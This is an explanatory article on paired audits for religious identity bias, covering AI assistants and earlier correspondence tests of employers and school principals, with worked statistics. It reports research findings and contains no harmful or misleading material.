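# Paired audits for religious identity bias in AI assistants

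## What a paired audit measures when the subject is an AI assistant

A paired audit tests for unequal treatment. An investigator sends the same request twice, changing one detail about the person who appears to be asking, and compares the replies. Social scientists have long used the method to detect discrimination by employers and officials, mostly through correspondence tests, in which the investigator sends written requests from fictitious people, such as job applicants. Researchers now run similar tests on AI assistants like ChatGPT, and one of the details they change is the user's religion.

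ChatGPT received about 70 million requests about religion a week between September 2025 and September 2026, according to OpenAI figures reported in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026). About 45% concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. About 22 million requests a week dealt with religious texts, 16 million with practices and holidays, and a similar number with beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance.

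These are counts of topics, and a topic is an unreliable guide to the user's own faith. Christian Today's *Half of Christian questions on ChatGPT are attempts to understand the Bible* cautions that some of the people asking may want to learn about a religion they do not hold. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about modern Paganism and other minority faiths, which the company's report does not explain. Still, somebody who asks every week for help with a Lent reading plan has given the assistant a fair idea of their religion. The assistant may also keep that information between sessions. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that assistants increasingly retain names, stated background and past conversations.

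Few researchers have studied whether religious identity changes an AI assistant's replies. Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026) reports a count from a group of four religious universities, in which 0.2% of more than 12,000 papers on AI bias, or about two dozen, address religious bias. The universities have a stake in the subject, and the share depends on which papers are counted, since general-purpose bias tests often include some questions on religion. But *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of financial advice, also describes the literature as "scant and still emerging".

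### The cue, the outcome and the controls

A user writes, "My landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" The auditor sends two otherwise identical copies of this request in separate, fresh conversations, one opening with "I'm Muslim" and the other with "I'm Christian". The opening sentence is the cue, the detail that signals religion. A cue can also be a name, a dialect, membership of a church football club or something the user mentioned last week.

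The outcome is whatever the auditor compares, such as whether the assistant refused or whether it mentioned the small-claims court. If the outcome differs between the two groups of users, the auditor has measured a disparity. A disparity counts as bias only when nothing relevant to the request justifies it. Assistants also personalize their replies based on what they know or infer about a user, and sometimes they should. For example, an assistant has a reason to answer a Muslim and a Christian differently when they ask about funeral arrangements, but no obvious reason to do so when they ask about a dispute over a deposit.

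Abeliuk and colleagues, who propose common rules for audits of this kind, want every version to contain the same base request word for word, so that any systematic difference in the replies can be traced to the cue. This is easy when the cue is a stated religion. A name also leaves the request unchanged, but "Fatima" suggests an ethnicity, a sex and perhaps a family history of migration as well as a religion. Because the name is a bundled cue, an auditor who finds that Fatima and Emily get different advice cannot tell which association caused the difference. Abeliuk and colleagues accept this ambiguity for the sake of realism, since real names carry all these associations at once, and they advise reading the result as a response to the whole bundle.

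Comparing Muslim users with Christian users doesn't show how the assistant treats a user who mentions no religion. A careful auditor therefore sends the request a third time with no identity signal, which gives the no-disclosure baseline. A difference from this baseline may not be due to religion, because "I'm Muslim" is also a personal remark with no evident bearing on a deposit. The assistant may react to that, perhaps with a warmer or longer reply. A placebo disclosure such as "I'm a teacher" shows how much of the change comes from disclosing any personal detail.

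Two versions of a prompt can mean different things even when the base request is identical, and the placebo does not catch every such difference. A tenant who mentions being Muslim in a complaint about a landlord may be hinting at discrimination, so an assistant that adds a paragraph on fair-housing law has made a sensible guess about why the user mentioned it. "I'm a teacher" gives the assistant no reason to make that guess, and "I'm Christian" probably does so less often. Abeliuk and colleagues describe the same difficulty with social status. A user who claims to be "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm" signals high status but also supplies facts that may properly shape the answer.

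### First-person and third-person audits

The deposit example is a first-person audit because the religion in it is the user's. A third-person audit varies the identity of someone the model describes, judges or decides about, such as an applicant whose résumé it ranks or a character in a story it writes. Most research on bias in language models has been third-person.

The best-known result on religion comes from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-3 was not a chat assistant and simply continued whatever text it received. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) gave it openings that named a religious group, such as "Two Muslims walked into a", and examined the continuations. Violence appeared in 66% of the completions about Muslims. *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026) puts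 the rate at between 5% and 15% when the same opening named Jews, Christians, Buddhists or other groups. Only the name of the group changed, so the test had the form of a paired audit.

Later attempts to repeat it gave less consistent results. *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts* (2022) reports two runs of 300 completions each on a later version of GPT-3. Across both runs, about 3% of the completions about Muslims contained violence, compared with none of those about Christians or Hindus. The paper also found that the characters named in the prompt were not the perpetrators in 27% of violent completions. If the original data contained a similar share, the original 66% figure overstates how often GPT-3 portrayed Muslims as violent.

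Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2023), in *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models*, also found only a weak effect in InstructGPT, a successor that OpenAI had trained to avoid biased and toxic text. The effect grew several-fold when they replaced the word for the religion with common personal names associated with that religion. ChatGPT showed a bias many times stronger than InstructGPT's with either kind of prompt. The 66% figure therefore describes one model in 2021 and is a poor guide even to that model's immediate successors.

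It also cannot show how an assistant treats a Muslim user, because the Muslims in the experiment were story characters and the person typing the opening could have been anyone. The experiment measured violent content in stories, which has no direct counterpart in a reply to a tenant. It is reasonable to suspect a connection, since a model that associates Muslims with violence might draw on that association when it infers what a user is like. But a model could write violent stories about Muslims and still give a Muslim tenant the same advice it gives a Christian one.

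The opposite failure is also possible. Abeliuk and colleagues describe a model that passes every third-person test but gives some of its users poorer medical advice or more hedged career guidance. In their example, two users ask for help with a salary negotiation, and one gets assertive tactics while the other gets a few cautious suggestions. An audit that examined only how the model writes about other people would miss this difference. Abeliuk and colleagues conclude that a good score on one kind of audit cannot substitute for a score on the other.

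### What changes when a model replaces a human subject

An employer who received two identical letters from two applicants would notice, so investigators who test people have to vary the wording or send each version to a different employer. An assistant that starts each conversation afresh has no record of the earlier request. The auditor can put both versions to the same subject, word for word, and can repeat them as often as the budget allows. (This assumes that the auditor has switched off any memory between conversations.)

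Detection is still a concern here, though a smaller one. Some auditors prefer names and other indirect cues because, as Abeliuk and colleagues explain, explicitly mentioning a sensitive attribute can trigger safeguards that hide how the model would otherwise behave. The stronger effect of names in InstructGPT is consistent with this concern. An audit that relies on "I'm Muslim" alone may therefore understate the model's bias.

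Auditing an assistant allows more control than auditing employers, but it supports a narrower claim. The average across a thousand employers reveals something about a labour market, whereas a thousand requests to one assistant all test the same subject. The result extends to similar requests made to that version of the model, and the jump from InstructGPT to ChatGPT is a reason not to extend it further.

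Replies to the same request can also vary by chance, because a language model composes a reply by repeatedly drawing the next fragment of text from a set of likely candidates. A borderline request may be answered one time and refused the next, so one pair of contrasting screenshots is very weak evidence. An auditor needs many pairs, or many repetitions, before a difference means much.

The auditor also has to turn free-text replies into data. Refusals are comparatively easy to count. Replies might differ more subtly in their richness of vocabulary, their amount of hedging, which facts they include, whether those facts stay the same, or what salary they recommend when a user asks. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend measuring several such outcomes and choosing them in advance, since an auditor who tries twenty and reports the one that differs will nearly always find something. The choice of outcomes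 matters particularly for religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) criticises earlier work for measuring what models produce, such as stereotypes and refusals, while neglecting what they leave out.

Large audits often use a judge model, a language model that rates the replies of other models. Israelsen and colleagues, who studied advice on changing religion, had OpenAI's GPT 5.4 rate 3,640 replies on a scale from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Six people then independently rated 28 of the replies. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.96 among the six people and 0.90 between GPT 5.4 and their consensus.

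The exception was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the judge, GPT 5.4, and the human raters differed by 0.8 points. Gemini often praised blending two faiths. The human raters took this as encouragement to convert, since the user would gain new beliefs, while GPT 5.4 tended to take it as discouragement, since the user would keep the old ones. However, the paper also describes GPT 5.4 as the more encouraging rater, which is inconsistent with this account. An error like this does little harm if it affects replies to every group equally. But if replies to Buddhists discuss blending more than replies to Catholics do, the judge can produce a disparity that isn't in the replies, and 28 replies are not many for ruling that out.

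### A worked example

In this invented example, an auditor writes 1,000 requests, sends a Muslim and a Christian version of each to the same assistant, and records only whether the assistant refused.

| | Refused the Christian user | Answered the Christian user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused the Muslim user | 60 | 26 | 86 |
| Answered the Muslim user | 14 | 900 | 914 |
| Total | 74 | 926 | 1,000 |

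The assistant refused the Muslim user 86 times and the Christian user 74 times, a gap of 12 in 1,000, or 1.2 percentage points. To judge whether chance could easily produce this gap, the auditor needs its standard error, which is roughly how much the gap would typically differ from its true value if the auditor repeated the audit with another thousand requests of the same kind.

Suppose the auditor ignores the pairing and treats the two sets of replies as answers to unrelated requests. The uncertainties of the two refusal rates then add up:

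√(0.086 × 0.914 / 1,000 + 0.074 × 0.926 / 1,000) = √0.000147 ≈ 0.0121, or 1.21 points.

The gap is about as large as its own standard error, which is unremarkable. But the requests were the same ones. The assistant refused 60 of them whoever asked and answered 900 whoever asked, and those 960 give no hint of which way it leans. The lean shows only in the 40 discordant pairs, where one user got an answer and the other a refusal. The formula for paired data uses them directly:

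√(26 + 14 − (26 − 14)² / 1,000) / 1,000 = √39.856 / 1,000 ≈ 0.0063, or 0.63 points.

When the auditor analyzes the same data as pairs, the gap becomes 1.9 standard errors. Whether the assistant refuses depends mostly on the request itself. Both versions share that request, so its effect cancels when the auditor subtracts one result from the other. Without pairing, the auditor would need about 3,700 requests per group to reach the same precision.

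The 40 discordant pairs also allow an exact test. If religion made no difference, each would be as likely to go against the Muslim user as against the Christian, like a fair coin toss. The chance of 26 or more heads in 40 tosses is 0.040. Doubling it, because a lean against Christians would have mattered just as much, gives a p-value of about 0.08. An assistant with no lean would produce a split at least this uneven in about one audit out of twelve.

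At the usual 5% significance level, the auditor has established neither a disparity nor equal treatment. The 95% confidence interval for the gap in refusal rates runs from just below zero to about 2.4 percentage points. If the true gap were 2.4 points, the assistant would be refusing Muslim users about a third more often than Christian users.

Some discordant pairs will have nothing to do with religion. If the auditor had sent the Muslim version twice, the assistant would have refused a few borderline requests one time and answered them the other. These random differences go in both directions about equally, so they make a gap harder to measure but don't create one. Asking each version several times reduces this noise.

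The controls can change what the gap means. Suppose the assistant refuses 50 of the thousand requests when the user discloses nothing and 72 when the user says "I'm a teacher". The Christian user's 74 refusals are then close to what any personal remark would bring, while the Muslim user's 86 are noticeably higher. If the assistant had refused the teacher only 50 times, mentioning either religion would appear to increase refusals, and comparing only Muslims with Christians would have missed most of the effect.

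## Job applications and school e-mails that state a religion

Most correspondence tests on religion have studied employers, because employers expect to hear from strangers and callbacks are easy to count. The investigator first needs a believable way to state a religion in a document that has no obvious place for one.

### Student clubs on American résumés

Sociologists at the University of Connecticut used student clubs to signal job applicants' religion. Wright and colleagues (2013) applied for jobs in New England, and Wallace, Wright and Hyde (2014) repeated the experiment in the American South. UConn Today's *Great Resume, Too Bad About Your Religion* describes the method. The researchers invented recent graduates and randomly put each one in a control group or made them Catholic, evangelical, Jewish, Muslim, pagan, atheist or "Wallonian", a faith that does not exist. For instance, a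 Muslim applicant was an officer of the "Muslim Student Group", while a control applicant belonged to something like the "Student Association".

Each employer received four résumés, which differed enough to seem to come from four different people. Random assignment spread these differences evenly across the religions.

In New England, the researchers sent 6,400 applications to 1,600 job postings. Applicants with any religious identity, which the researchers took to include atheism, received 19% fewer contacts than the control group. Muslims received 32% fewer e-mails and 48% fewer phone calls. The Southern study was half the size, with 3,200 applications to 800 jobs, according to First Things' *Wallonians Need Not Apply*. Religious applicants there received 29% fewer e-mails and 33% fewer calls, and Muslims received 38% fewer e-mails and 54% fewer calls. These percentages don't show how rare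 callbacks are. The researchers' own account, Christianity Today's *Your Faith Might Cost You Your Next Job* (2014), gives Muslims 12.6 contacts per 100 résumés, about 40% fewer than the control group, which implies about 21 for the control group.

The control applicants also disclosed a club, which served as a placebo disclosure. The Wallonians disclosed a religion about which no employer could have had an opinion, yet employers still called them back less often. Wallace attributed this to "a fear of the unknown" (Religion News Service, 2014). There is some reason to doubt that explanation, because Christianity Today places the Wallonians in the middle of the ranking with Jews, evangelicals and Catholics, whom employers surely know about. A general reluctance about religion on a résumé would explain the results for all four groups, with an additional penalty for Muslims.

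The applicants in both studies had names typical of the white American majority, so the experiments left out most of the people whom employers would ordinarily take for Muslims. According to Jewish World Review, Wallace thought that employers would probably discriminate more against Muslims with Arabic names, but the experiments could not test this. Valfort (2018), in *Anti-Muslim Discrimination in France*, points out that an employer who sees an Anglo-Saxon name next to a Muslim student group may also assume that the applicant converted, and may feel differently about converts than about people who grew up Muslim.

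Giving the Muslim applicant an Arabic name does not isolate the effect of religion, because the name also signals origin. In a French study that Valfort cites, "Yassine Mokraoui" differed from "Clément Meunier" in apparent origin as well as religion. Experiments on headscarves have a similar drawback, since a headscarf signals religion, sex and often foreign origin.

### Applicants from the same country

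Adida, Laitin and Valfort (2010) separated religion from national origin in France by comparing two fictitious job applicants of Senegalese background, a Christian named Marie Diouf and a Muslim named Khadija Diouf. Senegal has long had both Christians and Muslims, so neither woman looked like a convert, and employers could infer the same family origin from their shared surname. Marie was about 2.5 times as likely as Khadija to get an interview.

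Both women were also active in a religious association, so the experiment could not separate affiliation (which religion a person belongs to) from religiosity (how religious the person is). An employer might have no objection to Muslims in general but still avoid one who seems devout.

Valfort varied religion and religiosity separately in her next experiment. All her applicants had the surname Haddad, came from Beirut, moved to France as teenagers and became French citizens in 2008. Their first names (Michel or Nathalie, Mohammed or Samira) and their Catholic or Muslim secondary schools in Beirut showed the religion they grew up in. Their volunteer work as scout leaders showed how religious they were as adults. Some volunteered with the Catholic or Muslim scouts, and others with an association that describes itself as *laïc*, or non-religious. For a year from September 2013, Valfort answered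 accountancy job advertisements across France, sending one application to each so that no recruiter could compare two. Christian and Muslim applicants accounted for 3,331 of the 6,231 applications.

Employers called back 18.4% of the Christians and 11.7% of the Muslims. Among non-religious applicants, the gap was small (16.1% against 12.9%) and could be due to chance. Being religious raised the callback rate for Christians and lowered it for Muslims, so religious Muslims had to send about twice as many applications as religious Christians to get a callback. Men account for most of the gap between the religious applicants. Employers called back 17.9% of the religious Christian men and only 4.7% of the religious Muslim men.

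Valfort later surveyed 206 recruiters to check whether they understood the scouting line as she intended. About three-quarters thought that religion mattered a lot to a leader of Catholic or Muslim scouts, and 62% thought it mattered little to a leader of non-religious scouts. She also sent applications from Jewish candidates called Dov and Esther, who did not fare significantly worse than the Christian candidates. Employers therefore held something more specific against Muslims than belonging to a religious minority.

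Employers may also have read the first names as a sign of how far each family had assimilated, since Michel is an ordinary French name and Mohammed is not. Valfort gave some of the religious applicants the name Adam, which suits either faith. Muslim men did better as Adam than as Mohammed, while Christian men did worse as Adam than as Michel. She takes this as another effect of religiosity, but a preference for French-sounding names would produce the same order.

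Valfort's explanation of the gap is also open to question. Economists distinguish taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes a group or expects colleagues and customers to dislike it, from statistical discrimination, in which the employer uses group membership to guess how an individual will perform. Valfort concludes that the hiring gap was statistical, because non-religious Muslims faced little penalty and because outstanding qualifications appeared to cancel the penalty for being religious. Yet the gap between Muslims and Christians was no smaller among outstanding applicants as a whole. Among outstanding religious men, employers called back 26.4% of the Christians and about 5% of the Muslims (the second figure is calculated from her averages).

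### Ethnicity and gender among Muslim applicants

In the draft paper *Muslims Need Not Apply?*, Yukich also used the American method of listing a student association, and added Arab names. She sent 1,000 résumés to 1,000 entry-level openings in eight cities in 2015 and 2016. The résumés carried the names Christopher Smith, Jessica Smith, Youssef Ahmed and Fatima Ahmed, and came in Muslim, evangelical and no-religion versions.

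Overall, employers called back 15% of Muslim applicants and 17% of other applicants, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They called back 13% of applicants with Arab names and 19% of those with white names, a significant difference. Some of the gap between Arab and white names may still be a reaction to religion, because when Yukich asked people online for the ethnicity of Youssef and Fatima Ahmed, about 15% answered "Muslim".

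The white applicants give a clearer test of the effect of religion, which differed by gender. Jessica Smith got callbacks from 25% of employers when her résumé mentioned no religion and 14% when it mentioned the Muslim association. For Christopher Smith, the rates were 19% and 21%. Youssef Ahmed had the lowest rate of all, 8%, when his résumé mentioned the association.

Yukich argues from this that anti-Muslim discrimination depends on who the Muslim is. She may well be right, but some of these differences are probably noise, because she sent only about 100 résumés for each version of an applicant. The penalty for white Muslim women therefore amounts to about eleven callbacks. Fatima Ahmed's callback rate nearly doubled, from 10% to 19%, when her résumé explicitly identified her as Muslim, and it is hard to see why employers would prefer that.

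### Affiliation, religiosity and the kind of signal

A factorial design varies several signals independently, so the investigator can estimate the effect of each. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta, 2025) recommends such designs for separating the signals that a name combines.

Devos, Lippens and Baert (2026), in *Religion Versus Religiosity*, studied hiring in Belgium. They showed each of 177 recruiters four invented candidates, laid out like interview notes in personnel software, and asked them to rate from 0 to 10 how strongly they would advise inviting each candidate to the next round. Candidates had Belgian, Polish or Turkish names. Their photographs could include a cross pendant, a headscarf or, for Muslim men, a beard. Candidates volunteered at a community organisation, a Catholic church or a mosque.

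A candidate with a Belgian name could therefore volunteer at a mosque, and recruiters judged religious signals from both majority and minority candidates. The design did not fully separate religion from ethnicity, because Polish names appeared only with Christian signals and Turkish names only with Muslim ones.

Only the volunteering had a clear effect. Volunteering for a church or mosque lowered the rating by 0.68 points compared with volunteering for a community organisation, and there was no sign that the penalty differed between church and mosque. The pendant, headscarf or beard lowered it by 0.27 points, which chance could explain. Whether the signals were Christian or Muslim made no significant difference.

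The recruiters also stated which religion they thought each candidate had, and how religious the candidate seemed. They rated candidates they took for Christians 0.72 points lower than candidates whose religion they could not tell, supposed atheists 0.64 lower and supposed Muslims 0.48 lower. These three figures do not differ significantly from one another. Each extra point of perceived religiosity, also on a scale from 0 to 10, went with a rating about 0.07 points lower, which was just short of significance at the usual 5% level. The researchers assigned the signals but not the recruiters' impressions, so these results are correlations.

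Perceived religiosity explained little of the volunteering penalty, which fell only from 0.68 to 0.64 points when Devos and colleagues took it into account. Recruiters rated candidates they took for Christians or Muslims as more honest, agreeable and conscientious than candidates whose religion they could not tell. But they expected colleagues to be less willing to work with someone who volunteered at a church or mosque. The researchers suggest that such volunteering places a candidate in a community apart from the mainstream.

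The volunteering result is somewhat fragile. It shrinks to 0.31 points and loses significance when the researchers give more weight to recruiters whose answers appear truthful on a statistical test. It grows to 0.85 points when they drop the recruiters most inclined to give socially desirable answers. The result also loses significance under one of three corrections for testing several hypotheses at once.

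The field experiments deserve more weight than the Belgian survey for the comparison between Muslims and Christians. Employers in the experiments believed they were dealing with real applicants, whereas the Belgian recruiters knew they were answering a survey and lost nothing by answering fairly. The survey is more informative about the choice of cue, because a researcher who had used only the photographs would have concluded that religion made no detectable difference.

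### E-mails to school principals

The closest human parallel to asking an assistant for help is a study of American public schools. For *Do Street-Level Bureaucrats Discriminate Based on Religion?* (2020), Pfaff, Crabtree and colleagues e-mailed the principals of 45,710 schools in 33 states in April 2016. Each principal received one message from a parent who was thinking of enrolling a child and wanted a meeting. As with an assistant, a stranger sent a short text to a recipient who was supposed to serve everyone.

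Pfaff and colleagues named the parents Isaac or Rebekah Adam and the children Jonah or Sarah. They chose Old Testament names because these suit both Christians and Muslims and are common enough in America that an atheist might have one too. They randomly presented the parent as Protestant, Catholic, Muslim or atheist, or, for the baseline, gave no information about religion.

The researchers also randomly varied how strongly the parent expressed the belief. In the mildest version, it appeared only in a quotation below the parent's name, saying that Christianity, Catholicism, Islam or atheism "teaches that life is precious and beautiful". The quotation was adapted from the atheist Richard Dawkins, but the e-mails credited it to Billy Graham, Pope Benedict, the Prophet Muhammad or Dawkins, respectively. A stronger version added that the parents were raising the child to be a good Christian,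 Catholic, Muslim or "Atheist Humanist" and wanted to make sure they could do so at the school. The strongest version added that they wanted to protect the child from anything that ran counter to their beliefs.

Within two weeks, 43.1% of the principals had replied. The table shows the change in the probability of a reply, in percentage points, relative to parents who disclosed nothing.

| Parent's identity | Quotation only | Quotation and question about the school |
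|---|---|---|
| Protestant | +0.1 | −5.4 |
| Catholic | +1.2 | −6.6 |
| Muslim | −4.6 | −8.7 |
| Atheist | −4.7 | −13.8 |

The Protestant and Catholic figures in the first column are statistically indistinguishable from zero. They work as a placebo, since they show that principals did not mind religious quotations in general. The Muslim and atheist parents made the same request and lost more than a tenth of their replies. A quotation under a signature is irrelevant to whether a parent should get a meeting, so it is fair to call this disparity bias.

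The second column is harder to interpret because the parent asks for an assurance about religion as well as a meeting, which gives the principal more work and possibly a legal worry. Replies fell for all four groups. The strongest version produced almost the same results as the one in the table, perhaps because principals already expected a demand for special treatment.

Pfaff and colleagues conclude that discrimination grows with the intensity of belief, and that principals avoid families who seem likely to take more work. That is true when the comparison is with parents who disclosed nothing. When Muslim parents are compared with Protestants who used the same words, the gap is 4.7 points with the quotation alone and 3.3 points with the question added, so adding the question did not hurt Muslims more than Protestants. The gap between atheists and Protestants did widen, from 4.8 to 8.4 points.

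The researchers found few places where principals behaved better. The gaps were about the same in richer and poorer areas, in Republican and Democratic areas, and in primary and high schools.

The researchers who e-mailed school principals deliberately counted replies without scoring how helpful they were. Only some principals replied, and those who replied to Muslims may have been unusually well-disposed, so comparing their replies with those sent to Protestants would no longer be a fair experiment. The same concern applies to Valfort's finding that recruiters wrote slightly less friendly rejections to Muslims, since she could score only the rejections that recruiters sent. The concern is less serious for an AI assistant, which nearly always replies.

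Each principal received only one version of the e-mail, so the experiment cannot show that any particular principal was biased. Some ignored the e-mail because they were busy.

### How a threshold can create a gap

In 1993, the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised an objection that applies even to a perfectly executed correspondence test. Neumark's *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012) restates it and proposes a remedy.

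A résumé shows an employer only some of the qualities that make a good worker. An investigator can give two groups identical résumés, and the employer may believe that the unseen qualities are equally good on average in both groups but vary more in one. The employer would then expect more unusually good and unusually bad applicants in that group. If the résumé falls short of the standard for an interview, only unusually good unseen qualities would make the applicant worth seeing, so the more varied group gets more callbacks. If the résumé is comfortably above the standard, the employer worries only about unusually bad unseen qualities, so the same group gets fewer callbacks.

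In symbols, let *q* be the quality that the résumé shows, *c* the employer's standard and *σ* the spread of the hidden part, which follows a bell curve around zero. The probability of a callback is then

Φ((*q* − *c*) / *σ*),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. In this invented example the employer has no preference between groups A and B, but *σ* is 1 for A and 1.25 for B.

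| Résumé | *q* − *c* | Callbacks, group A | Callbacks, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | −1 | 15.9% | 21.2% |
| Weak, with an extra qualification | −0.5 | 30.9% | 34.5% |
| Strong | +1 | 84.1% | 78.8% |

An investigator would report discrimination against A after sending out only weak résumés, and against B after sending out only strong ones. The choice of résumés can also hide a real preference. Investigators rarely know how their invented applicants compare with the real competition, so they cannot easily tell whether or how that choice has distorted their results.

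Neumark's remedy is to vary the qualifications and measure how much each group gains from them. Suppose the employer also subtracts a penalty *γ* from applicants in group B, so that their probability becomes Φ((*q* − *γ* − *c*) / *σ*). In the table, the extra qualification raises the value inside Φ from −1 to −0.5 for A, a gain of 0.5, and from −0.8 to −0.4 for B, a gain of 0.4. If the qualification is worth the same in both groups, B's spread must be 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 times A's. Multiplying B's −0.8 by 1.25 gives −1, the same as A, so the penalty is zero and the whole gap comes from the difference in spread.

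The calculation assumes that employers use a threshold, that the hidden part follows a bell curve and that the qualification has equal value in both groups. The last assumption is the most doubtful. In an American experiment with black-sounding and white-sounding names, better résumés raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for black ones. Employers could see more hidden variation among black applicants, or they could give black applicants less credit for the same achievements, which is another kind of discrimination. An investigator can partly check the assumption by varying several qualifications, because the ratio should be the same for each if it holds.

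Neumark and Rich (2019), in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten earlier experiments on race, ethnicity, immigrant origin and sexual orientation. They still found discrimination in housing, but about half the labour market estimates fell to near zero, lost significance or changed sign.

Valfort applied Neumark's method to religion. The method required something that changed callbacks equally for Muslims and Christians, and she used whether the job was permanent or temporary. Her estimate of the Muslim penalty hardly changed, from 6.7 to 6.6 percentage points, and the estimated spreads did not differ significantly. These results are somewhat reassuring, but when she divided the 6.6 points into a part due to the penalty itself and a part due to the spread, neither was statistically significant. The data therefore provide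 little information about the first part, which Neumark's method is meant to estimate.

The objection is weaker against the school experiment. Principals were not judging job applicants, but they may still have a rough cut-off for how much trouble a family is likely to be, and may find some families harder to predict. Such differences in spread have little effect on reply rates when about half the recipients reply, because half of any bell curve lies on each side of its middle, however wide the curve is. At the overall reply rate of 43%, the spread for Muslims would have to be about 40% smaller than for other parents to produce the 4.6-point gap. The baseline rate was probably closer to 50%, since most of the disclosures lowered replies, and at that rate the spreads would have to differ even more.

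### A model that sees only the text

The objection can apply to a language model even though the auditor knows every word that the model received. An employer in a correspondence test also sees only the text. Neumark observes that all employers should then make the same decision about the same résumé, and he has to assume that firms differ or make random errors to explain why they don't. The problem arises from what the reader assumes about facts that the text leaves out, and a model's response can also depend on such assumptions.

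Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked phone, and the assistant has to judge whether the phone belongs to the user. If its training had led it to treat the intentions of Muslims and Christians as equally good on average but those of Muslims as more variable, it could refuse Muslims more often than Christians when the request looked fairly innocent and less often when it looked suspicious. Only testing can show whether any assistant behaves like this, but it is possible even for an assistant that sees only text.

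The objection matters less here because the auditor usually has a simpler question. Heckman and Siegelman were concerned with the penalty that an employer attaches to a group, and a difference in spread between groups can be mistaken for that penalty. To find that stating a religion changes the assistant's reply, an auditor only has to show that the replies differ by more than chance. A belief about variability might explain the disparity but would hardly justify it, and a Muslim who gets no help with a locked phone is no better off if that belief was the cause.

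The auditor cannot assume that the gap on one set of requests holds for another. A test of borderline requests might find a bias against Muslims that disappears or reverses on other kinds of requests. The auditor can check this fairly easily with an assistant by sending requests that range from plainly harmless to plainly unacceptable, each with both identities, and seeing whether the gap keeps the same direction. Outcomes without a threshold avoid much of the problem, as Neumark notes of experiments on price quotes. The salary an assistant tells a user to ask for is one such outcome.

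An assistant's replies to the same message also vary by chance. If mentioning a religion made them vary more, the refusal rate could change even though the assistant was no more reluctant on average. Sending each version several times would show whether this happens.

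## Names, dialect and stated identity: whether different cues agree

OpenAI has audited ChatGPT by changing the user's first name. ChatGPT's Memory feature stores facts from earlier chats, most commonly the user's name. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) estimates that ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats.

The researchers took 1.1 million English prompts from paying users' real conversations and generated new replies as though the user had a different name. They used only the opening message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have changed what the user wrote next. They compared women's names with men's, and White-sounding names with Asian-, Black- and Hispanic-sounding ones.

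GPT-4o, the judge model, rated the replies on nine measures of quality, such as accuracy and clarity, and its ratings did not differ significantly by gender or race. The researchers also used it to look for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. At first they told GPT-4o which group had received each reply, and it labelled nearly every difference harmful, often even after they swapped the groups. They then hid the groups and asked GPT-4o whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or whether neither would.

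Some apparent stereotypes arise by chance. One real prompt asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If the assistant were equally likely to choose either meaning for each user, a quarter of the pairs would give the woman education and the man engineering, and another quarter would do the opposite. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate of reversed stereotypes from the rate of stereotypes, which gives zero in this case.

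In a random sample of chats, the net rate of gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model. It was higher for open-ended tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2% when asked to write a story, while the others stayed below 1% on every task. The rates for race were generally lower, but they are less trustworthy because GPT-4o's ratings correlated less with average human ratings for race (0.75 for Asian-White comparisons, 0.67 for Black-White and 0.34 for Hispanic-White) than for gender (0.86).

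Across the 66 tasks the researchers studied, gender stereotype rates were roughly twice as high when they stored the name in Memory as when they stored it in Custom Instructions, a profile that users write about themselves. The two sets of rates correlated at 0.94. One likely reason for the gap is that ChatGPT's Custom Instructions come with a warning to the model that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests.

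OpenAI's audit did not test for religious bias. Names give some information about religion, but the researchers chose and grouped the names by gender and race, so a low rate of bias for either is not evidence that Muslims and Christians get equal treatment. The researchers published the text that surrounds a user's profile, so outsiders can repeat the test with a profile that states a religion.

### Four cues for the same group

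Auditors usually treat a name as a stand-in for a group. If that is justified, other cues for the same group should lead to the same conclusion. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this for race and gender in the United States, using 14.8 million prompts with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and two smaller open models, LLaMA-3.1 8B and OLMo2 7B.

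The prompts asked for advice. A user with unexplained weight loss asked whether to see a doctor, a software engineer asked what salary to request, and an employee without overtime pay asked whether the employer was breaking the law. The models had to answer with yes, no or a dollar figure. The researchers chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, so they could count any gap between groups as bias. They signalled the user's race in four ways.

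| Cue | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Name | A stored note with a first name, such as Tyrone |
| Explicit label | A stored note that the user is, for example, a Black male |
| Dialogue history | An earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group |
| Dialect | The same request in African American Vernacular English |

For each request, the researchers took the model's answer with a cue and subtracted its answer without one. This gave them a list of shifts for each cue, one per request. They then correlated the lists. A correlation near 1 means that two cues raise and lower the answers to the same requests.

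Different cues for the same racial group produced shifts that correlated at about 0.66 on average. Names and explicit labels agreed fairly well, at about 0.84. Dialogue histories correlated with the other cues at about 0.7, and dialect at only about 0.49. The type of cue mattered much more than the particular examples. Three lists of names that barely overlapped produced almost identical shifts, with a correlation of about 0.99.

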